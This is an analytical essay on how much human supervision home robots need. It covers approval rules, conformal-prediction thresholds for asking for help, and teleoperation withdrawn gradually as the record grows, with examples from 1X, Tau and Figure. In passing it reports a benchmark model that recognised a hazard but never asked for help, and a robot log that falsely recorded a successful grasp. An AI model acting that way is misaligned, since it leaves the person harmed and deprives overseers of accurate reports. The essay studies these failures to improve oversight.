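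| Anything on its way to the bin | Permanent loss | Approval, or a holding tray |

A robot can follow the rules about weight and heat without knowing what it is holding, because it can measure both. The rules about medicines and keepsakes are harder to follow. A strip of tablets looks a lot like a strip of mints, and the most valuable thing in the room may be a chipped mug that belonged to the woman's husband, which only the household can put on the list.

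The American-Norwegian company 1X had a simple version of such a list when it opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said NEO can't pick up overly heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, adds that cooking is completely blocked at first.

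Hardware limits probably don't fully explain these bans. 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists a lifting capacity of 154 pounds (70 kg), a carrying capacity of 55 pounds and an arm payload of 18 pounds, so the robot should be strong enough to handle many heavy objects. In company demonstrations described in Al Bayan's *بأوتار صناعية.. «1X» تطور يداً روبوتية تنافس حركة الإنسان*, a newer version of the hand poured tea and used a screwdriver, and 1X says it can detect an object starting to slip. Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Even a demonstration that the hand can hold a knife safely wouldn't settle whether the robot should carry one past an 82-year-old.

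A ban on hot, heavy and sharp things is easy to remember and covers the objects most likely to injure someone directly. But read strictly, it stops the robot from bringing the woman a hot cup of tea, and it leaves out her tablets and photographs. It would probably also leave out the priceless Ming vase that Road to VR's writer worries about, since the vase is unlikely to count as heavy.

For jobs that NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a session with a remote operator. This also creates three tiers of jobs, those the robot does alone, those that need an operator and those it may not do, but the robot's skill decides which jobs go to the operator. Picking up a box of pills is easier than loading a dishwasher, but a mistake with the pills could do more harm. A maker that sends only difficult jobs to a person may leave the robot to do some of the most dangerous ones alone.

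What the robot does with an object matters as much as the object itself. Moving a bank statement to the wrong shelf causes brief annoyance, but throwing it away, shredding it or leaving it in a pocket that goes through the wash is more serious. A sensible default is to let the robot move most things freely but require consent before it destroys, discards or permanently alters anything. The loss from breaking an ordinary glass is roughly the price of a new one, plus the risk from the shards. A photograph has no shop price, so the best guide to L is probably what the woman would pay not to lose it.

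### What graded rules do well, and who supplies the numbers

A fixed list makes the robot predictable. The woman knows that it will bring her tea without asking but wait for consent before it hands over the pills. The list also makes the robot easy to audit. If the log shows that it handed over pills without consent, the daughter can tell that it broke a rule without understanding its software. A replacement carer can quickly learn "never knives, ask about medicines, don't throw anything away."

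The first weakness is that someone has to supply p and L, and the available figures for p aren't much help. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that humanoids made by the Californian company Figure completed 56 percent of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, by the company's own measure. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, where a failure such as a badly folded towel hurts nobody. The household needs the rate of harmful errors, which could be far lower than the 44 percent failure rate in these trials.

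If a robot failed at 44 percent of its laundry attempts, and one failure in 50 ruined a €100 wool jumper, the chance of ruin per attempt (p) would be 0.88 percent. With a catch rate of 0.8, requiring approval would prevent about €0.70 of harm per attempt, enough to justify asking. If only one failure in 500 ruined the jumper, approval would prevent about €0.07 and asking would not be worth the time, even though the robot's completion rate would be the same.

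Makers may not know their robots' limits either. Tau Robotics rents out cleaning humanoids in San Francisco for $30 an hour and has technicians supervise them remotely. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, says the company is still testing what the robot can do. "We are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are," he told CBS News in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

Supporters of graded rules can fairly answer that a household doesn't need precise numbers. Approval for the pills would still be worthwhile if the estimate were 50 times too high, and approval for the mug still wouldn't be if the estimate were five times too low. Rough tiers work well for jobs like these, where the estimate is far from the point at which approval becomes worthwhile. They work less well for the jumper, which is closer to that point. Rough tiers also assume that an action stays in the same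 tier from one day to the next.

L is also hard to estimate. The €30,000 for a fall might cover an operation and some weeks of care, but it leaves out the harm to a woman who can never live alone again. The people who estimate L also have different interests. If the daughter approves the pills, she has to deal with the interruptions, while the risk falls on her mother. If the maker's remote operator approves them, the maker pays the operator's wages and may count only the part of the loss for which it expects to be liable. The daughter and the maker could both apply the same formula honestly and still put the same pill box in different tiers.

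## The case for letting the robot decide when to ask

A fixed list makes a robot ask too often in easy cases and too rarely in strange ones. Under graded rules, the woman's robot waits for approval every evening, even when there is only one pill box on the shelf. But it carries mugs without asking, so it might bring her one in which her grandson left paintbrushes soaking in white spirit. Some robotics researchers would rather have the robot estimate how likely it is to be wrong each time it acts, and call a person only when that estimate passes a threshold. The approval formula would then use a new estimate of the chance of error for each action instead of an average for a whole type of job.

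This is a form of on-call help, so it works only if the robot is unsure before it makes a mistake. The language models that some robots use for planning can be confidently wrong, so researchers need a way to turn a model's stated confidence into a measure a household can rely on.

### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that later researchers have extended in several ways. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among them as in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each answer serves as its confidence in that answer.

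A model that gives an answer 80 percent may be right only half the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, corrects for this by testing the model on cases where people already know the right answer. In the woman's house, it could work like this:

1. The daughter collects 99 of her mother's past requests, called calibration cases, and notes the right action for each.
2. The robot scores the right option in each case. The score is 1 minus the confidence the model gave that option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
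3. The daughter chooses an error rate, say 10 percent, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. When a new request comes in, the robot scores every option in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, or none, it asks.

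If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, an option needs a confidence of at least 0.3 to stay. The table shows two evenings when the woman asks for her tablets. On Tuesday, the carer has put the boxes back in the wrong order.

| Option | Confidence on Monday | Confidence on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Evening box | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Morning box | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Vitamins | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Something else | 0.03 | 0.05 |
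| Result | Brings the evening box | Asks whether to bring the evening or the morning box |

If the new request comes from the same mix of situations as the 99 old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, from lowest to highest. In the first 90 places, it is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest old score, so the right option stays on the robot's list at least 90 percent of the time. If other options stay too, a person picks the right one.

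This argument holds even if the model is poor. A worse model assigns less confidence to right answers, which raises the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two answers on the list whatever they were. The robot still met the target of 85 percent correct plans, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent with the better model.

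For a task with several steps, the method uses the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step as its confidence for the whole task, so one threshold covers the full sequence.

### What the first robots achieved

Ren and colleagues tested the method on two physical set-ups. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put things away or threw them out. They compared the method with a robot that never asked and with a simpler rule, which adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined confidence passes a chosen level.

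| | Never asks | Simpler rule | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: correct plans (target 75%) | 41% | 76% | 76% |
| Sorting food: tasks completed | 38% | 72% | 74% |
| Sorting food: steps with a request | 0% | 72% | 58% |
| Kitchen: correct plans (target 85%) | 62% | 87% | 87% |
| Kitchen: tasks completed | 51% | 75% | 76% |
| Kitchen: tasks with a request | 0% | 81% | 67% |

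Asking for help let the robots complete nearly twice as many sorting tasks and about 50 percent more kitchen tasks. It also took a lot of a person's time, since the sorting arm asked at least once in 92 percent of its trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot with clearer orders would probably ask less.

The kitchen robot planned correctly in 87 percent of tasks but completed only 76 percent. Like approval, the guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the text given to the model fully describes the scene and that the person answers correctly, which the woman may not always be able to do.

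### Doubt about movements

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements instead of choosing from a list of options. Mistakes often build up gradually, for example when the gripper drifts a little further from the mug with each movement, so the robot may have no single wrong choice to ask about.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses a movement model's internal signals to estimate how likely the current attempt is to fail. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, which can change during the task. When the alarm goes off, the robot can stop, go back a step or ask for help. The detector learns from successful and failed attempts, and it also worked on tasks that were not in its training data.

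In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small program to decide at each step whether a robot arm in a toy kitchen needed help, based on how uncertain the robot's model was about each part of the next movement. When people had labelled every training step, the program caught 78 percent of the steps that needed help, and 80 percent of its requests were justified. A conformal threshold on a single overall measure of uncertainty caught slightly more, 82 percent, but only about a third of its requests were justified. The pattern of uncertainty over time seems to matter more than the total.

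Labelling every step takes an expert a lot of time. Karli and colleagues also tried telling the program only whether each whole attempt had succeeded. This version rarely interrupted a successful attempt, making 0.12 requests on average compared with 0.71 for the version given step labels. But when an attempt was going to fail, it first asked at about step 8 instead of step 6, and it caught only 19 percent of the steps that needed help. That delay could matter if the robot were holding a full mug over someone's lap, though it might not with a toy carrot.

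A household cares more about whether the whole task succeeds than about individual steps. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore count failed tasks to decide when the robot should ask. The robot estimates how far its next movement is from what an expert would do, and asks if the gap exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run complete tasks at many settings. They keep the settings with so few failures that the result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above the limit, then pick the one at which the robot asks least.

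In simulation, this approach met the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set and fell 1.1 percentage points short in the other. But the targets were only 35 to 80 percent, and the robot asked for help at 14 to 66 percent of its decision points. For one model, average success rose from 62.8 percent without help to 72.0 percent when the robot asked at about half of its decision points. It was 65.5 percent when the robot asked just as often but at random, so choosing when to ask helped. The "expert" that answered the robot was another trained program. It replied immediately, which the daughter can't do several times a minute.

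Asking a person helps with only some kinds of doubt. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a system that can respond to doubt by asking for clarification or by retraining its movements. In the house, the woman can tell the robot which mug she wants, but her answer won't help if it keeps fumbling the handle. The system assumes that it always predicts the results of its actions correctly, which is a lot to assume in a cluttered kitchen. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploration robot uses its own condition and the results of earlier requests to learn when a person's help is likely to be useful. A home robot could similarly learn that the daughter can identify a pill box from a photograph but can't free a wheel from a rug.

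### What the guarantee leaves out

The error rate is an average over all tasks. Suppose the robot does 1,000 tasks with a 10 percent error rate, and 20 of them involve medication. Its 100 failures could include all 20 medication tasks without exceeding the promised rate. It would then fail only 80 of the other 980 tasks, or about 8 percent, so it would look slightly better than advertised to the daughter. Calibration might not reveal the problem either, because at the same proportion only about two of the 99 calibration cases would involve medication, and both could have scores above the threshold.

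The 90 percent success rate is also an average over the calibration sets the daughter might have collected. With 99 cases, the true success rate for her set will typically be within about three percentage points of 90, but it can be lower. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the same variation in a robot safety method, where coverage was right on average but changed from one set of data to the next. Ren and colleagues use 400 cases and a stricter threshold to get a 99 percent chance that their set meets the target.

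A more serious problem is that the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. None of the daughter's 99 requests involved a mug of white spirit, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The robot may notice that something is odd, or it may be quite sure that the mug contains tea. Supporters of this view wanted a robot that handles strange cases better than a fixed list does, but the guarantee is least useful in those cases.

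In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how well failure detectors perform when conditions change. They added clutter and unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting and reworded instructions. They also tried training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes, such as one with a soft toy near the cube the arm had to pick up. They scored detectors from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of failures a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

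On a real robot arm with one movement model, the original *SAFE* detector scored 0.41 and the improved one 0.54. Both did worse than calling every attempt a failure, which scored 0.73 because more than half the attempts failed. With another model, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the original and 0.77 for calling every attempt a failure. Training on altered scenes helps, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee when a home changes in ways nobody anticipated.

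The method also measures how unsure the robot is, not how much harm a mistake could do. If two identical mugs are on the shelf, the robot may be split evenly between them and ask the daughter, although either would do. If it is 95 percent sure about the wrong pill box, it won't ask anyone. Even a model that recognises a danger may not ask about it. In a simulated cutting task in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini identified the hazard to a person in all 100 runs, but it never asked for help and ended every run in an unsafe state.

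### Separate thresholds, recalibration and weighing harm

Calibrating severe actions separately is supporters' good answer to the problem of averages. The daughter could set a 1 percent error rate for medication and use only medication cases to find the threshold, so good results with tea couldn't hide bad ones with pills. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) develops a related idea in general statistical terms, with a guarantee that holds separately for each action the system takes.

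Collecting enough cases for a separate pill threshold is difficult. The formula requires at least 99 cases for a 1 percent error rate and at least 999 for 0.1 percent. If the woman takes her pills once each evening, that would take more than three months for the first threshold and almost three years for the second. Until then, the formula gives a position beyond the last score, so every option passes and the robot asks every time. The pill threshold would therefore begin as an ordinary approval rule and could remain one for a long time.

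The maker could collect cases faster by pooling many homes, but those cases might not resemble the ones in this home. Recalibrating in each home would address that, and Ren and colleagues imagine a robot that collects its calibration cases by interacting with the person it lives with. Labelling 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. A daughter could reasonably do that once, but she might have to repeat it whenever the kitchen, the prescriptions or the robot's software changed.

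Calibrating movements at home would be harder. Liu and colleagues can reset a simulated scene, run the same task at every candidate threshold, and count the failures. In a real kitchen, those failures could break mugs. Liu and colleagues' robot also stores the expert's corrections in its memory, which changes how it behaves, so they recalibrate with fresh cases after every update. A robot that keeps learning would therefore need regular testing to keep its guarantee. Simulation can reduce this work. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation and calibrated it on a small set of real attempts, and it did better than one trained and calibrated only on the real attempts.

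A robot could consider the possible harm of a mistake, as well as its own doubt, when deciding whether to ask. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) does this for clinical decisions. Its method adds a penalty for harmful actions in severe cases and tests how often they happen, alongside the usual check that the right answer is among the options. A robot that worked this way could ask about a pill box when it was 95 percent sure, yet choose between two mugs without asking when it was only 50 percent sure. The method hasn't been tried on robots, and someone would still have to decide how bad each mistake is, as with graded rules.

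For now, combining these methods looks more practical than using any one alone. The household could require approval for pills, however confident the robot is, and let it decide when to ask about tea and post. When unsure, the robot would make requests beyond those on the fixed list, but it would still make all the important ones.

### When a robot may act unasked

A robot that can judge when to ask might also judge when to help without being told. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, distinguish three levels of initiative. A reactive robot knows what the person wants and how she will go about it. A collaborative robot knows what she wants but has to work out how she likes to do it. An unprompted robot has to use her habits to infer what she wants, for example that she will soon want her slippers.

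They judge such a robot by comparing what happens with what the person would have done without it. The robot is useful if it saves her effort or achieves something she values, and it does harm if she has to undo its work. A simple rule follows from this. If q is the chance that she wants the action, B is the effort it saves her and U is the cost of putting it right, the robot should act unasked only when

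q × B > (1 − q) × U

which is the same as

q > U ÷ (B + U)

If undoing an unwanted action takes as much trouble as the help saves, the robot needs to be more than 50 percent sure the person wants the action before doing it without asking. If undoing it takes nine times as much trouble, the robot needs to be more than 90 percent sure. It can therefore reasonably fetch the slippers early, but it should ask before throwing out yesterday's newspaper, and especially before throwing out a letter.

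Predicting what people want is harder than it looks in tests on recorded data. Patel and Chernova took two earlier methods that had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68 when predicting a fixed record of someone's day, and ran them in three simulated households, where a language model played the user and could accept, undo or redirect the robot's actions. The scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002. With the second method, the simulated user had to undo so much that she performed about 2.6 times as many actions as she would have without a robot.

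One method infers the user's goal and acts only when it is confident enough. It learns which of its placements the user keeps and avoids repeating one the user has just rejected. It saved a net 17.7 percent of the user's actions, while disturbing another 11.7 percent. A robot with perfect knowledge of the user's next moves would have saved 44.4 percent. These results come from a simulated user, and the scoring weights every action equally, so a misplaced spoon matters as much as a misplaced pill box.

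Some designers also set firm limits on when a robot may act on its own. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person at a desk by fetching things and putting them away. The robot is instructed to act only if a task is appropriate at that moment, and to leave alone any object the person is holding or touching. The rule about touch would protect a mug in the person's hand, but not a half-full one they have put down between sips.

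The robot's initiative could be most useful when she stands up, since that leaves little time for requests. It could roll to her side whenever she leans forward. It wouldn't need to be very sure she was getting up, because if she was only reaching for the remote control, it would have wasted just a short trip. But this could also make her rely on the arm even more, which is the risk Jae-Seong Lee warns about.

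## The case for close supervision first and less as the record grows

A robot that decides when to consult a person has to learn from cases that resemble the home it works in, and few such cases exist until robots are working in homes. Some companies therefore start with a remote operator who steers the robot or watches it closely, and they train the robot on what the operator does. The operator withdraws from each task once the robot has shown that it can manage it. The Singapore Consensus report similarly allows approval rules to loosen for reliable software agents.

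Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, describes this approach in the launch announcement for its factory humanoid, AIR. An operator controls AIR at the start of every job, so the robot is useful from its first shift. The company records every run and trains the robot on the recordings until it can do the job itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays on call for situations the robot hasn't met before. A factory robot may repeat one job thousands of times in that month, while the woman's robot brings her evening pills only about 30 times.

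### How a robot learns from interventions

Suppose the robot is reaching for a mug and its gripper drifts left. An operator takes over, moves the gripper back and finishes the grasp. The log contains the camera images from just before she stepped in and the movements that fixed the problem. Engineers can use it to train the robot to make similar corrections in similar situations, and to train a separate detector to recognise the moments that tend to come before a takeover. A recording of a perfect grasp is less useful for this because it contains no example of how to correct a drifting gripper.

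The operator's timing strongly affects what the robot learns. If she takes over whenever it approaches a wine glass, it may learn to stop at grasps it could have managed. The detector learns to raise the alarm too late if she waits until a mug is already tipping.

Remote operation can also pay for itself while the robot learns. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, urges 1X to sell subscriptions to remote housework, in which workers miles away steer robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. The subscriptions would bring in money long before the robots could work alone, and the sessions would supply training data. Crowe, an editor at a robotics trade publication, had yet to see a humanoid do a load of laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. He expects reliable autonomy only in the distant future, so under his plan the operators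 could stay for many years.

### What the companies have put into homes

1X says NEO works autonomously by default, but also that early owners will get only basic autonomy. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what NEO can do alone, and suggests that a task longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. For unfamiliar chores, owners can schedule a session with a remote operator, which 1X calls Expert Mode. According to SMARTmania, the owner gives a 1X employee access by voice or phone at the agreed time, and the employee steers the robot through the chore with a VR headset. The owner can end the session at any time. 1X describes this as remote supervision, but the employee is controlling the robot directly. The company trains its AI on the sessions, so NEO should need less help with a similar job next time.

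In January 2026, 1X introduced a "world model", software that generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns the video into movements. 1X claims that the software works in the clutter and changing light of a home. SMARTmania reports that the robot still had trouble pouring and drawing, and that it needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement.

Outsiders have seen NEO do much less than 1X promises. Fortune (2026) reports that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, and that it sometimes falls over. SMARTmania describes an early press test, also under remote control, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Having an operator therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot stays upright.

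It isn't clear whether any paying customer has a NEO yet. 1X's order page lists US deliveries as starting in 2026, and OODA Loop's *1X NEO* reports a plan to reach the first private customers by the end of the year. 1X began production in California at the end of April and gave its own employees priority for the first robots. According to OODA Loop, 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

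Tau Robotics' robots already clean customers' homes in a pilot open to 1,000 San Francisco households. Chief executive Alexander Koch told CBS News that operators mostly direct where the robot vacuums, and that it can't yet walk upstairs. Operators also step in when it gets stuck. If something goes wrong, they can put it into a "safety mode", in which it lies down on the floor and effectively shuts down. Koch expects to phase the operators out around 2028 or 2029, once the robots are more self-sufficient.

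Koch says the operators also keep people and robots from getting too close. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall, and may thrash around and hit someone as they try to get up. He wouldn't want one anywhere near a child. Lying down is a sensible way to stop a robot that could otherwise topple, but it takes time and clear floor space, and the woman might be standing in that space in her house.

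Figure's evidence comes from a test in 30 unfamiliar homes, not from a service. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out that the robot had trained for the tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. By Figure's count, the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version that hadn't first learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour completed about 9 percent.

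According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task for an attempt to count as a success. For example, it had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. If a person intervened for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. This rule is good for judging whether a robot can work alone, because an attempt that needed a rescue can't count as a success. But an intervention that prevented an injury and a towel with its corners more than an inch apart both count as one failure, so the 183 failures don't show how dangerous the robot was.

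Figure designed and ran the test itself, and the results have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Others in the industry say the system doesn't generalise at all, according to Sina's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). But Figure posted about four hours of video, so outsiders can check some of its claims. ifeng's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the robot missed a grasp and tried again from another angle without help, but also that a person handed it the basket and that four towels took more than five minutes.

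### How long a clean record has to be

Koch's date is an estimate of when Tau's robots will be good enough to work alone, but the company also needs a way to tell whether they are. The simplest way is to count the actions the robots complete without a serious error.

Suppose each action has the same small chance p of a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of completing n actions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

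(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 actions without a serious error, the robot could still plausibly make one in every 100 actions. The table shows how long it would take to establish stricter limits on one robot's error rate.

| To show fewer errors than | Clean actions needed | At 50 actions a day | At one pill round a day |
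|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 days | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.6 years | 82 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years | about 820 years |

Pooling records from many robots shortens the wait. Robots in a hundred homes, each taking 50 actions a day, would reach 300,000 actions in 60 days, but they would need more than eight years to reach 300,000 pill rounds at one a day each. The 10,000 robots that 1X's factory can initially build in a year could do it in a month if each brought someone pills once a day.

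The household may not need a limit as strict as 1 in 100,000. With the earlier invented figures for the pills (€0.50 per request, a €5,000 loss and an 80 percent catch rate), the daughter's approval stops being worthwhile when p falls below 0.50 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 1 in 8,000. Showing that p is that low takes 24,000 clean pill rounds, which is 66 years for one robot and eight months for 100. Calculating the target this way also prevents the maker from choosing a convenient one afterwards.

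A fairly good robot will often fail the test. If its true error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300,000 actions without a serious error. To have an even chance, it needs a true rate of about 1 in 430,000. A robot that makes only one serious error can still pass, but it needs about 470,000 actions in total instead of 300,000, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. A company would get a misleading result if it restarted the count after each error and published only the clean run at the end.

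By this measure, the existing records are short. Even if none of Figure's 420 attempts involved a serious error, that would show only that such errors happen in fewer than about 1 attempt in 140. Market Business News reports that an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 parts at a BMW factory. If it did so without a serious error, its serious error rate there was probably below 1 in 30,000. But it was handling sheet metal in a plant that had added safety barriers, so that rate is very weak evidence of how it would handle pills in a kitchen.

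### Where the count misleads

The formula assumes that the robot stays the same, but an update can fix one fault and introduce another. If a maker updates the software every month, 100 robots at 50 actions a day complete about 150,000 actions between updates. Even a perfect record then shows only that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, and the count starts again the next month. This complicates the case for withdrawing supervision gradually, because a robot that learns from interventions has software that keeps changing. Figure avoided the problem in its test by using one fixed version of the software for each task.

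Homes also differ, and testing more actions in the same homes doesn't reveal problems that occur only in others. Suppose 1 home in 100 has something that regularly confuses the robot, such as two pill boxes of the same colour. A trial in 100 randomly chosen homes has a 37 percent chance of including no such home. By the same 3 ÷ n rule, 100 homes without trouble show only that fewer than about 3 percent of homes are troublesome, however long the trial lasts. For Figure's 30 homes, the limit would be 10 percent.

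The first homes to get a robot are rarely a random sample. Robot company employees who take a NEO home are unlikely to have much in common with an 82-year-old who has poor balance and memory loss. The employees also know what the robot can't do, and probably avoid asking for it.

Operators can make a record look better than it should. An operator who sees the gripper closing on the wrong box nudges it to the right one, the woman gets her tablets, and the log records a success. If operators catch a share c of serious errors, only 1 − c of them appear in the record. The upper bound on the robot's own error rate is then

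3 ÷ (n × (1 − c))

If operators catch 90 percent of the robot's serious errors, 300,000 actions with no uncaught error show only that the robot alone would make fewer than 1 serious error in 10,000 actions. The more careful the operators are, the less a clean record shows about how the robot would perform without them. The obvious remedy is to log every intervention and count it as an error, as Figure did. Some interventions will be unnecessary, so this overstates the robot's error rate, but that is safer than understating it when deciding whether to remove the operator.

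The robot's own log can also be wrong. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by the group Grid Robotics, describes a robot whose grasping software reports that it has picked up a blue cup while its wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The group wants robots to check whether a movement had the intended physical effect, and then whether that effect is what the person wanted. For the pills, this would mean checking that the woman has the right box in her hand. That check would not show whether she swallows the tablets, so the log could record a perfect delivery every evening even if she never took them.

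### Getting more from a short record

Supporters can answer some of these objections. A maker can release each update in stages, first to a few homes where operators watch closely, then to more. If an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1 in 1,000 actions, 20 robots each doing 50 actions a day have a 95 percent chance of making at least one such error within three days. The operators may prevent most of the harm, and the other homes keep the old software in the meantime. But a fault that appears once in 100,000 actions would almost certainly not show up in that time, so staged release protects mainly against more frequent faults.

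Keeping a separate record for each task stops people from trusting a robot with medicines just because it has handled mugs well. Separate records also help people see whether an update matters for a given task. If engineers change only how the robot folds towels, its record with pills may still count, although this is harder to establish when one large model controls both tasks.

Grid Robotics sorts the work people might delegate into four levels: single movements, whole tasks, workflows that combine several tasks, and standing roles. A good record at one level doesn't automatically justify trust at the next. If making breakfast takes ten steps and the robot completes each one 99 percent of the time, it completes all ten only about 90 percent of the time. In a standing role, the robot also has to notice what needs doing, and its record of following orders doesn't show whether it can.

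Counting near misses is probably the most useful way to shorten the wait. The robot may pick up the wrong box and put it back, briefly lose its grip or trigger a protective stop, and these happen more often than injuries. If there are 50 near misses for every serious error, showing that near misses happen in fewer than 1 action in 2,000 suggests that serious errors happen in fewer than 1 in 100,000. That takes 6,000 actions without a near miss, instead of 300,000 without a serious error. On the pill round, one robot would need 16 years to complete 6,000 actions, and 100 robots would need two months.

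The ratio of 50 to 1 is the weak point, because someone has to estimate it from past serious errors and it can change. An update that improves the grip would remove many of the slips without making the robot any better at reading labels. The maker would see far fewer near misses and could wrongly conclude that the robot had become safer with pills. Near misses of the same kind as the feared error are a better guide, so for pills the maker should count the times the robot picks the wrong box and leave out the times it drops one.

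None of this helps much with steadying the woman. A supervised start makes people safer only if the supervisor can prevent the early errors, and a remote operator can't stop a fall that takes a second. The robot also can't build a record without steadying somebody. A maker could begin with healthy volunteers in safety harnesses, then move on to frail people with a carer's hand on their back. That would be slow and expensive, and the volunteers would stand up quite differently from the woman, but it still seems much better than letting her be one of the first few hundred attempts.

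### When to relax supervision, and when to restore it

A household could relax supervision of a task once the upper bound on the robot's error rate is too low to make asking a person worthwhile, provided that the record comes from the current software and from similar homes. Going one step at a time is probably wise. The daughter might first approve every pill round, then let the robot deliver the pills while she watches, and later answer only its calls. Each step creates a record with less human help in it, which is better evidence for the next step.

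People should restore supervision faster than they reduce it, because waiting for statistical certainty would mean letting people get hurt first.

| Event | What returns |
|---|---|
| A serious error, such as the wrong tablets | Approval for every pill round, in every home with the same software, until the maker finds and fixes the cause |
| More near misses than usual | Live monitoring of that task |
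| A software update | The previous form of supervision for the tasks it affects, until they have a new record |
| New tablets, a new rug or a visiting grandchild | Closer supervision of the tasks involved while the change is new |
| Worse memory or balance | A fresh decision about every task that relies on the woman to notice mistakes |

The limit for near misses has to allow for chance. If the robot normally loses its grip twice a month, chance alone will produce six or more slips in a month about once in five years, so a household that restored live monitoring at six slips would rarely do so without reason. If the limit were three, chance alone would bring back live monitoring about one month in three.

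A company can return to closer supervision only if it still has people to provide it. If Tau dismisses its operators in 2029 and an update goes wrong in 2030, it will quickly need people who know how to steer the robot. Embodied AI's plan is better here because the operator stays on hand. The price of a robot that works alone should include the cost of keeping some trained operators, although companies hoping to save on wages may be reluctant to include it. A maker without spare operators can at least make the robot refuse the affected task, as long as the household has another way to get the pills.

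### Where periodic review fits

Once nobody is approving or watching a task, the accuracy of the robot's record depends on periodic review. A robot doesn't call for help when it is confident but wrong, so somebody has to check actions that it recorded as successful.

Random checks find common faults eventually, but they aren't enough for rare and serious ones. At 50 actions a day, the robot does 350 a week. If 1 percent of them go wrong without anyone noticing, and the daughter checks 20 at random each week, she has about an 18 percent chance of finding a mistake in one week and an 87 percent chance over ten weeks. To catch rare and serious faults, she should check every action of the relevant kind, including each pill delivery, each item the robot threw away and each protective stop, plus a small random sample of the rest. The maker can do the same across all its homes and find patterns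 much sooner, but then more strangers would see records of people's rooms.

How often to check depends on how much damage a repeated mistake can do before anyone looks. With a weekly review, a robot could leave out the same tablet seven evenings in a row. A week's delay is tolerable for most misfiled post but not for many missed medicines. The carer could instead check the empty compartments of the pill box every morning, which takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on the robot's log.

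## The case for leaving the level to the person who lives with the robot

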